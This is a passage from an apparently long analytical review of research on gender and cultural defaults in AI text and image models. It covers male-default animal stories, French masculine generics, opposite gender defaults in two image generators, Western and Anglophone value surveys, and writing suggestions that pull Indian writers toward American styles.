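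This is good evidence that a model's lean follows its data from word to word. It doesn't mean that the data caused 60% to 70% of the bias, or that the model is no more one-sided than the data. A straight line would still predict a model's behaviour perfectly if the model doubled every skew in its captions, or added ten percentage points of men to every word. Girrbach and colleagues say that the surplus of men in the images explains why CLIP treats men as the default, but the comparison between words can't establish that.

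The study didn't involve retraining a model on altered data, so other causes remain possible. For example, Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a version of CLIP whose training data isn't public.

To find out whether a model exaggerates a skew in its training data, researchers have to compare percentages in the data and the output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) did this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the training images and in the generated images, then subtracted the first distance from the second. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% in the generated ones, so the distance from 50% grew from 25 points to 40, which looks like an amplification of 15 points.

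But some captions mentioned gender, while the researchers' prompts asked only for "an engineer". Women made up 40% of the engineers in images whose captions mentioned gender, and 10% in the rest. People tend to point out gender when it's unexpected. Captions mentioned it for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. Because the prompts left gender out, the fair comparison is with captions that do too, and for engineers the amplification then disappears. Across all occupations, it shrank as the captions and prompts became more alike.

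| What Seshadri and colleagues compared | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.35 |
| Captions reused as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because some captions, such as "female mechanic", specify the person's gender. For reused captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. The researchers also left out occupations whose gender skew reversed between the data and the pictures, so the averages don't reflect those changes.

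The default was already present in how people write captions. Knowing this doesn't help a user who types "engineer" and gets men in nine of ten pictures, but it does change the diagnosis. A developer could add thousands of pictures labelled "female engineer" to balance the numbers of men and women, and still leave the plain word "engineer" attached mostly to men.

### How later training can reverse a lean

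*How far can bias go?* found that, when generating text, the base version of OLMo 7B closely followed the gender balance of its training data for each occupation, but mentioned women even less often than the data did.

The formula from *Verbalized Sampling* suggests that a small difference in raters' scores might be enough for later training to undo such a lean. With γ = 2, a 60/40 split in favour of male surgeons becomes 69/31 if raters find both kinds of story equally good. If the developer's instructions lead raters to score stories about women slightly higher, a bonus of 0.81β brings the split to 50/50, and a bonus of 2β makes 77% of the surgeons women. A bonus for stories about men would strengthen the original lean.

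Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this kind of pressure in an experiment. They took everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, for example one more individualist and one more collectivist, and trained copies of three models toward each side. Because the copies differed only in their training, the experiment gives much better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished products. The models came to favour the trained side even when they had started with the opposite leaning. Models trained on example answers chose that side for nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. The habit also spread to topics left out of the training.

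With more training, the models increasingly gave the trained answer even when explicitly instructed to answer from the other side, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, whereas companies train models for many aims at once, so a commercial model may not lose this much flexibility.

The makers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four of these copies write 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. For most of these occupations, the base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the jobs in the United States would suggest, and the odds of a female character rose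 with each later stage. They were 2.31 times the base model's odds after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. If a base model wrote 40% of its characters as women, odds 3.14 times as high would mean 68%. Other models also leaned toward female characters in work by Timoleon (2025), which the paper cites, though recent models don't all lean the same way in such tests.

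Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, since the base model can't follow instructions and needed different wording. The later stages shared a prompt, but their margins of error overlap, so the steady climb is less certain than the overall rise.

The cause is also unclear. In the example answers used for training, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A developer who checked those mentions would have predicted the opposite result. The stereotypes also remained after the shift. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the most likely to be men.

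## Masculine defaults in text, stories and images

Masculine defaults are easier to see when a request gives almost no cue about gender, as with a story about a talking bear or a picture of "a person", than when it names a job. A job title is a strong cue, and years of criticism have made companies careful about how their models portray surgeons and nurses. Masculine defaults also appear in the web text that models learn from.

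### The word "person" in web text

Philosophers and linguists have long argued that people treat men as the standard human and women as a special case. "He" appears more often than "she" in books and news, but this can't settle the question, because the gap is partly due to writers using "he" for anyone whose sex they didn't know.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used word embeddings instead. A word embedding is a list of numbers (300 in this study) that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as a direction in space and measure the similarity of two words as the cosine of the angle between their directions, with 1 as the highest score. "Scientist", for example, scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with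 "instead".

Bailey and colleagues used word embeddings built from Common Crawl's May 2017 crawl, which contained more than 630 billion words, to compare 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men, even when the researchers left out words such as "man" and "he", which can refer to people in general. The average gap was only 0.017 on the cosine scale, or a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Earlier work had found that the association of men with science and women with the arts was more than twice as strong.

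They also looked at 538 words for character traits. Three raters picked out the traits they thought typical of one sex, such as "sympathetic" for women and "grumpy" for men. Words for women were closer to the traits typical of women than to those typical of men. Words for men were about equally close to both, as you would expect if writers treat a man as a person who could have any character. The same pattern appeared with another 178 traits and with 252 verbs, but the difference for women was small and only just statistically significant in both sets of traits.

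These results describe a whole crawl, before any developer has filtered it or mixed it with other sources. A gap of 0.017 also does not indicate how often a chatbot will make the hero of a story a man.

### Ways of speaking

Cheryan and Markus's concept of a masculine default also covers styles of speech that a workplace or field rewards. Teleki and colleagues looked for such styles in 15,117 English-language podcast episodes, each from a different show. They used software to estimate how long men and women spoke in the first 30 seconds. They then sorted the words from the first ten minutes with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

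Some of the groups had an obvious subject, such as pregnancy or sport. Others were made up of words with little content, which the researchers took as signs of how people talk. One group beginning "like, know, really" was more common where women spoke more (a correlation of 0.33), and one beginning "going, know, think" was more common where men spoke more (0.20). A third group had a weaker link to men (0.12) and was also more common in episodes about business (0.24) and about technology and politics (0.11).

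Teleki and colleagues infer from the high pay in those fields that they reward a masculine way of talking. This is a weak argument. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between episodes, and the study didn't measure what the speakers earned or whether their wording was related to their pay. The lists are also hard to tell apart, because six of the top ten words in the list linked to men and business ("get", "like", "know", "people", "going" and "want") are in the women's top ten.

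The researchers then tested an OpenAI model that turns whole passages into embeddings. They replaced words from the women's list with random words from the men's list, or the reverse, and checked whether the passage moved closer to words such as "man" and "his" or to words such as "woman" and "hers". For example, "And I was going, hey" might become "And I was like, hey". When men's words replaced women's, 60% to 73% of passages moved toward "man" and similar words, depending on how long a woman had to speak in the first 30 seconds for the episode to be included.

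Teleki and colleagues infer that the model represents masculine wording more stably and may therefore work better for men. But they didn't measure its performance on any task, and their account of the reverse swap is inconsistent. In one passage, most of the men's segments move toward the men's words, and in another they move toward the women's. If the first is right, the text moved toward the men's words whichever list the new words came from, so the random swapping itself may have caused some of the shift. The study offers suggestive evidence about how one model stores language, but little evidence about the answers users get.

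### Talking animals

Stories offer more direct evidence, because a writer who uses a pronoun has to choose which one. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They combined seven animals with four places (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store) and ran each combination 50 times at two or three temperatures, producing 23,800 stories. They used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal, and its results closely matched their own labels on a sample of 200.

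The researchers chose animals partly because earlier studies of children's books had found that animal characters skewed male more than human characters did. They also suspected that companies had trained their models to avoid gender assumptions about jobs such as doctor and flight attendant, but had not considered animals such as bears.

The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. Another 38.2% used a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", and 19% repeated the animal's name instead of using a pronoun. Of the stories that gave the animal a gender, 95% made it masculine. Only 19 of the 3,400 dogs and eight of the 3,400 bears were female.

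People also favor masculine characters, but less strongly than the models do. For an earlier project with the data journalism site The Pudding, 1,327 people completed an almost identical story. They made 39.9% of the animals masculine and 13.4% feminine. Overall, the models made a similar share of characters male but almost none female.

The human figures are a rough guide. The respondents were The Pudding's readers, recruited through social media and email with a chance to win merchandise, so they don't represent the public. They also wrote only about the river, and the models' stories varied by place. In the river stories alone, 31.6% of the models' animals were masculine and 2.8% feminine. On this fairer comparison, the models wrote fewer male characters than people did. People were about five times as likely as the models to write a female one, compared with the six times that the paper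 reports using all four places. (The kitchen, which the researchers thought might bring out more female characters, had only 1.8%.)

Finkley and colleagues attribute the near-absence of female characters to an over-reliance on neutral wording. Walsh told UW News, in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), that companies may be using neutrality to avoid bias when a character's gender is unclear. She called this a hypothesis because the team could only test the models from outside.

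Neutral wording probably explains less than half of the drop in female animals. In the river stories, people gave 53% of their animals a gender, and a quarter of those were female. The models gave only 34% a gender. If they had kept the human split, 8.6% of all their animals would have been female, but only 2.8% were. The rest of the drop came from the models choosing male more often than people did when they assigned a gender.

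This calculation could be wrong if the models write "it" mainly where they would otherwise have written "she". The results for birds and cats are slight evidence of this. In Walsh's earlier survey of 300 popular children's books, they were among the few animals slightly more often female than male. The models made 96% of birds and 82% of cats neutral or ungendered, more than any other animal.

The differences between models also suggest that neutrality is an incomplete explanation. The last column of this table shows, of the animals that had a gender, the share that were feminine.

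| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

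Neutral wording doesn't seem to explain the shortage of female characters. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, but when it did assign gender, its split was closest to the human one. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often, yet only 1.8% of its animals were female.

GPT-5.1 also had a much stronger male bias than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so newer models aren't necessarily more balanced. More than 77% of GPT-5.1's dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice were male, while 99.3% of its birds were called "it". Mistral's model wrote nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Only Claude wrote at least one female character for every kind of animal. Finkley and colleagues think post-training probably explains some of these differences, but they couldn't rule out differences in pretraining data or model design.

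Changing the temperature made little difference, which isn't surprising given the narrow range. For a choice between two words with a 95/5 split, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 only changes the split to about 91/9.

Gadhia and colleagues found that models from the Olmo 3 family made workers female more often than American employment figures would suggest. But when the characters were animals, an Olmo 3 model wrote more than three males for every female. A developer who tested only stories about jobs could conclude that the model tended to write female characters, while a parent using it for bedtime stories about animals would get mostly male ones.

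All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stories were very short and in English. The study also identified gender by pronouns alone, so it would miss the gender of a bear called "Mrs Bear" but never "she".

### The masculine in French

An English writer can avoid the choice by repeating "the bear". This is harder in French, where every noun has a grammatical gender and many words for people have two forms, such as *étudiant* for a male student and *étudiante* for a female student. French conventionally uses the masculine for a mixed group or for someone whose sex is unknown, so *les étudiants* can mean either male students or students in general. Linguists call the second use a masculine generic. The nearest English equivalents are "policemen" for officers of both sexes and "he" for any reader of a book.

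Readers don't seem to interpret masculine generics as neutral, even though that is the intent. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) cites an experiment with words for groups of people, such as beauticians and politicians. English speakers followed job stereotypes and pictured beauticians as women. French and German speakers tended to picture men when they read a masculine plural, even for jobs associated with women.

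Doyen and Todirascu measured how often six chat models used masculine generics when answering ordinary questions about no one in particular. They compiled more than 16,000 French nouns for people, removed prompts about specific men, and used GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, to check whether ambiguous nouns such as *facteur* ("postman" or "factor") really referred to people. At least one masculine generic appeared in 27.57% of replies to prompts that contained none, and in 78.55% of replies to prompts that contained one.

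The jump between those figures partly reflects how often the replies mentioned people. Many replies in the first group didn't mention people, but roughly 69% to 76% of those that did contained a masculine generic. Prompts in the second group already mentioned people, so the replies were more likely to mention them too.

Counting nouns gives a better comparison. Masculine generics made up 54% to 59% of the nouns for people in the first group, depending on the model, and 77% to 80% in the second. Users who write in the masculine probably receive more masculine generics in response, but the difference is closer to 20 percentage points than 50. The comparison is still imperfect because the two groups contained different questions.

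French speakers also use masculine generics. The study included two collections of human answers, one from French Wikipedia users and one from volunteers who wrote example conversations for the Open Assistant project. Masculine generics made up 61% and 65% of the nouns for people in these collections, slightly more than in any model's replies to the first group of prompts. On these prompts, the models seem to follow ordinary French usage without exaggerating it.

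The models rarely used alternatives to the masculine. Forms that name both sexes, such as *il ou elle* ("he or she") or *vendeur(euse)* for a salesperson, were equivalent to less than 1% of the nouns for people in every model's replies. Neutral nouns such as *personne* were more common, at 15% to 18%, but fell to between 5% and 9% when the prompt used the masculine.

The masculine generic is standard in French, and French newspapers use it too. It therefore differs from the missing female bears, where the models depart from what people write. The six models were also small or fairly old, among them GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current models may handle French differently.

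### Two image models with opposite defaults

A model that draws a realistic person can't avoid gender by using "it", as a model writing text can. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "an individual", "a person" and "someone", with 400 pictures per prompt from each model. Software then classified the apparent sex, race and age of the people in all 3,200 pictures.

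The models had opposite defaults. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6% of its pictures, and Gemini drew women in 93.7%.

| Prompt | Men in GPT Image 1.5 | Men in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The software could only answer "man" or "woman" and will have made mistakes, but misclassification is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

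This suggests that training data alone don't determine the default. Girrbach and colleagues found more men than women in a large public collection of web images, and older work that Balestri cites found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" looked most like light-skinned Western men. If a surplus of men in web images were enough to make the default person male, both of the newer models should lean male, but one leans heavily female.

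However, the comparison can't show what caused the difference, because neither company's training data is public and Google's may have included more women. Dierking and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that later training can reverse a gender lean.

Balestri speculates that Google may have trained its model to counteract a male bias and overcorrected, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to the web. His own results give a reason to doubt this, because training aimed at diversity should also have changed the racial mix, yet the software classed 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures as white and none of the 1,600 as Black or Asian. Gemini's people also looked young, at 26.5 years on average, and the women in both models' pictures often wore visible makeup. Another guess is that raters preferred pictures of attractive young women.

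The results also vary widely with the wording of the prompt. GPT Image 1.5 produced almost only pictures of men for "a human being", but 72.5% of its pictures for "someone" showed women. This may be because web captions use the two expressions for different sorts of pictures, much as Seshadri and colleagues found that captions with and without gender words accompany different pictures of engineers. A researcher who tested only "someone" would have concluded that GPT Image 1.5 treats women as the default.

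### The UN's "one in five"

Two UN articles give a widely repeated statistic about sexist text without naming the study, its date or the models. In June 2026, UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* stated that about 20% of language models' responses were sexist or misogynistic when the models completed sentences beginning with a person's gender. UN Geneva's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* repeated this as "about one in five responses". The figure seems to show that the problem in text goes well beyond missing female characters, but without the study's details, readers could easily assume that it describes the chatbots they use now.

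Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* credits the figure to research by UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development* traces the sentence-completion test to a 2024 UNESCO study. The Star's *International Women's Day* (2024), an AFP news agency report, gives the launch date as 7 March 2024 and the models as Llama 2, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5.

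GPT-2 came out in 2019, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 as its leading model a year before the study appeared. NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 was the least biased of the study's three models. UN Women doesn't break the 20% down by model, so it's unclear which of them the figure describes. The figure is evidence about models from 2023 and earlier, so it can't serve as an estimate for 2026.

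The UNESCO test also did not measure which gender a model assumes by default, because its prompts stated the person's gender. The 20% refers to demeaning content, such as descriptions of women as their husbands' property. A model that produced no such content could still write thousands of stories with almost no female animals.

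## Western defaults in values, norms and writing

A model's assumptions about culture are harder to spot than its assumptions about gender, because a single word like "he" rarely reveals them. A story can describe a wedding with a white dress, a tiered cake and a best man without naming a country. Researchers look for cultural defaults in two main ways. They give a model a survey about values and see which country's average answers are closest to the model's. They also ask for advice or a piece of writing without naming a culture, then work out whose customs the text follows.

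### A map of national averages

The best-known survey measure places models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which plots countries by their answers to ten questions. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the topics: happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two short indexes, of post-materialism and autonomy. A statistical procedure reduces the ten answers to two scores. The first runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The second runs from traditional values to secular ones. A country's position is the average of its people's scores.

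Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (added in a later version of the paper). They prompted each model to answer as "an average human being" or used a similar phrase. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each of 107 countries and territories.

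GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. All five models leaned toward self-expression, while their positions between traditional and secular values varied. Tao and colleagues describe this as a lean toward English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The United States isn't among the three nearest countries they list for each of four models.

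The map shows each country as a single point, which hides differences within it. A student in Mumbai and a farmer in Bihar may disagree on most of the ten questions, and a model near India's point might not answer like either of them. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) found that on some subjects, such as economic values, models can agree with one another without matching the variety of people's answers. Two models can also share a position on the map while answering individual questions differently. People's answers to such surveys correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's answers correlate with its behaviour in everyday use.

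A model's position also depends on how researchers ask. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test in English with 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative barely moved Qwen2.5-3B, but it moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, which is about the average distance between GPT-4o and the countries on Tao and colleagues' map.

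To see how much of a model's answer was noise, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable pairs (42%). This is a good reason not to call one model more Western than another based on a small difference in coordinates. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that models lean Western as a group, because the denominator measures only how much models differ from each other. If every model gave the same very Western answer on average, the denominator would be close to zero, and even slight noise would produce a huge ratio.

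All ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the map. This is a loose test, though, because half the map covers a wide range of values, and two small Qwen models had secular-values scores that were above the top of the researchers' chart. The other two models refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave no rating for whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, did not answer about national pride. These questions are among the best at distinguishing cultures, so training a model to avoid sensitive opinions also removes some of the best evidence about its values.

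### Models built in China

If models took their values from their makers' countries, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. The Chinese government also requires them to embed socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and ten American ones. The models responded to 36 statements about moral concerns such as loyalty and care, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable. The study compared each model's pattern of answers with those of thousands of individual Chinese and American respondents.

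On both surveys, every model that could be scored answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese respondents by an average of 0.30, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly. A few topics explain much of it. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

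The same data show that a national average can describe individuals poorly. On the moral statements, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese respondents' answers. But the models leaned toward Americans much more strongly.

Haslett and colleagues could only speculate about the causes, because the companies don't publish their training data. The large share of English in web text is one possible cause. Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, or adopted American ideas of what makes an answer harmless. The last explanation fits Ryan and colleagues' finding that post-training moved Llama 2's answers toward American opinion.

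Another survey had less uniform results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) scored eight models on psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. They added up the differences between each model and each of six countries. Five models were nearest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest, with a total difference of 52 points, compared with 87 for GPT-5. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were nearest to Iran.

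Such a match can be a coincidence. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of many countries with real survey scores. The portrayals all clustered near the middle of the scales. The models seemed to portray India best, but only because its real scores are close to the global average. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 may resemble Iran for a similar reason, though Luther and Brown didn't test this.

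In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), the same two researchers compared six models with only the United States and China. They used English and Chinese prompts, each with an American identity, a Chinese identity or none. DeepSeek's two models were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched China closely when prompted in Chinese. The distances are rough. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76 points from the United States in this study and 52 in the other, perhaps because the researchers worded the questions and scaled the scores differently.

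Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues seem to contradict all this in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026). They built a set of 281 statements from an online debating site, then asked two American models in English and two Chinese models in Chinese whether they agreed. The American models generally agreed that governments should ban unpaid internships, while the Chinese ones tended to disagree, which fits surveys showing greater acceptance of hierarchy in China. The two pairs of models differed in the same direction as the two countries on all six of Hofstede's dimensions.

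However, that comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed, so it leaves out what they had in common. On the World Values Survey questions, Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models were slightly nearer to Chinese opinion than American models were, but that all of them were much nearer to American opinion. None of this survey work covers the Chinese models released in 2026.

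### What models write when nobody names a culture

Many users ask chatbots how to behave in some situation, but few ask for a rating of abortion from 1 to 10. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about how to behave in *The Culture Within*. They built 9,261 short scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do. The scenario comes from the guide's page on Indonesia, where people usually put a gift aside to open later, but the scenario's text doesn't mention the country.

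Each model chose between two options (set the present aside or open it right away) and also wrote its own advice. Two other models then judged whether the advice matched the country's custom, and human checkers agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 3 12B from Google and Qwen 3.5 27B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

When a prompt doesn't name a country, the answer shows whose customs the model assumes. In free-form answers, the advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) far more often than those of the other 70 countries. The gap was much smaller in multiple-choice answers.

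Part of that difference comes from chance. A model that would never suggest the Indonesian custom on its own would still pick it half the time if it guessed between two options. If models guessed in every such case, multiple choice would halve the gap.

| Model | Anglophone advantage in free writing (points) | Half of that, if models guessed | Anglophone advantage in multiple choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
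| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 10.9 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.6 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

On this rough calculation, guessing could explain nearly all of the difference for Qwen and most of it for Llama, but not the result for Gemma. Arif and colleagues emphasise instead that models often recognise a custom without recommending it. Even when the prompt named the country and the model picked the right option, its own advice matched the custom only 65% to 81% of the time. Whatever the cause, a multiple-choice test understates the default in the answers people read.

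Naming the country cut the free-writing gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues conclude that users outside Anglophone countries must supply context that Anglophone users don't have to, like the invented user in Lahore who had to send a second message about her wedding toast. For countries outside the Anglophone group, when a custom went against a model's usual answer, the advice followed the custom 61% to 67% of the time if the prompt described it without naming the country, compared with 88% to 92% if the prompt gave both.

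The size of the gap may depend on the source, the Cultural Atlas. The Australian broadcaster SBS hosts it, and a guide for Australian readers might focus on foreign customs that would surprise them. Arif and colleagues also treated each country as a single culture, wrote every prompt in English and tested only mid-sized open models.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, found a similar default in the internal features of Gemma 2 9B. They recorded which features became active when the model processed statements about each of 22 countries. Then they gave it creative writing prompts that didn't mention a country and checked which country's pattern each response most resembled. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%, whereas an even split would give each country about 4.5%. But the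 method matches every response to some country, however weak the resemblance, so it can't show how many responses were culturally neutral.

Results for imagery are more mixed. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked a Gemini 3 Flash model to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts. For each concept, they collected 20 completions for each of five countries and 20 with no country specified. They then turned the metaphors into embeddings and measured whether the average metaphor with no country specified was closer to the American average or to another country's.

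| Concept | Default significantly nearer to the United States than to | Default significantly nearer than the United States to |
|---|---|---|
| Death | China, India, Brazil | none |
| Time | India, Brazil | none |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | none | Japan |
| Family | none | none |

Six of the 20 comparisons pointed to the United States, two pointed elsewhere and 12 showed no clear difference. The two exceptions were among the weakest results, and 20 tests should produce about one false positive by chance. But some of the American matches are doubtful too. For death, 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors described a clay pot shattering and the air inside it rejoining the sky, and most of the Chinese ones described a leaf falling back to its roots. Almost any general metaphor would be far from those two images without being particularly American. The Anglophone default in advice about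 manners may therefore not extend to everything a model writes.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

None of these tests involved users. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined whether users were disadvantaged. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one about a favourite food, one about a celebrity, one about a festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

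The prompt behind the suggestions included the topic but not the writer's country. The system's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. The suggestions adapted once the text contained something Indian, but unlike with a chatbot, a participant couldn't tell the system where she lived.

The average time per piece fell by 35% for Indians, from 278 seconds to 180, and by 30% for Americans, from 232 seconds to 161. The difference between those savings wasn't statistically significant.

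Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans gained more, because Indians accepted more suggestions (25% of those shown in a typical piece, against 19% for Americans) and got less out of each one. They measured this by dividing a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. This is a poor measure of benefit, because someone who accepts six suggestions gets half the score of someone who writes at the same speed but accepts three. Indians also wrote more slowly without any suggestions, which would lower their score however well the suggestions suited them.

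The evidence that Indians had to make more corrections is also weak. They changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of pieces, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The researchers report this difference as significant, but their test treated 100 overlapping samples of the same pieces as independent data. Judging by how much those samples varied, the four-point gap could easily be chance.

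The change in style is better established. Indian and American pieces on the same topic scored 0.48 for embedding similarity without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Writing also became more uniform within each country, so a shared assistant might cause some convergence whatever its culture. But Indians' assisted writing moved further toward Americans' natural style (0.22 standard deviations) than Americans' did toward Indians' (0.12), though both shifts were small.

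The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell whether a piece's writer was Indian or American. It was right for 90.6% of the pieces written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, and always answering "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails. A request for leave doesn't need to mention food or festivals, so the suggestions probably affected more than the choice of subject.

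The suggestions barely changed how often Indian participants chose to write about Christmas. Five of the 36 with suggestions did so, compared with three of the 24 without. The difference was in how participants described Indian subjects. In the paper's examples, a piece about Diwali written without suggestions mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one written with them has more about family gatherings, happiness and warmth.

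The sample was small, and 85% of the Indian participants had a degree. They had all signed up to a website that operates in English, so they may have been more familiar with American culture than most Indians. People less familiar with American culture might find the suggestions less useful or be more likely to reject them.

### Western, Anglophone or American?

Some survey results suggest that models suit users in Chicago better than those in Paris or Amsterdam, though the term "Western default" implies little difference. When Luther and Brown told their eight models to answer as French people, all eight scored closer to real Americans than to real French people, by an average of 72 points across the six dimensions. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) tested whether models' answers in several languages fitted American values better than local ones, and found an American bias in five of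 six models in Dutch, three of six in Danish and none in Portuguese.

The free-writing studies point to English-speaking countries in particular. Arif and colleagues' comparison can't show where the rest of the West belongs, because it groups Germany and Sweden with Thailand and Kenya. Agarwal and colleagues call pizza and sushi Western suggestions, but including sushi in a list of favourite foods seems more typical of a modern American city than of the West in general.

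Models could have an American default even though GPT-4o's values were closest to Finland's, because models don't seem to resemble the average American. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models' opinions on American policy matched those of younger, college-educated liberals. Such people are probably more secular and tolerant than the country as a whole, so a model that answered like them could land nearer to northern Europe than to the United States on a map of national averages. None of these studies tested that explanation, but it fits Haslett and colleagues' finding that answers about homosexuality and casual sex account for much of the models' distance from Chinese respondents.

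"Anglophone" is the most accurate of the three labels for advice and other open-ended writing, while "Western" is still a reasonable rough description of values. The choice of label affects who counts as poorly served. A study that compares only Western and non-Western users would miss a French user who gets American advice, and one that assumes the model's defaults match American culture would miss a religious conservative in Texas.

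## How shared models carry one set of defaults into many products

The defaults described so far belong to individual models. A company that builds a product on a model can change much of the model's behavior, so whether users encounter these defaults depends on the product. If the company leaves a default in place, users can try a competitor's product, but that helps only if the competitor's model behaves differently.

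### The layers between a model and a user

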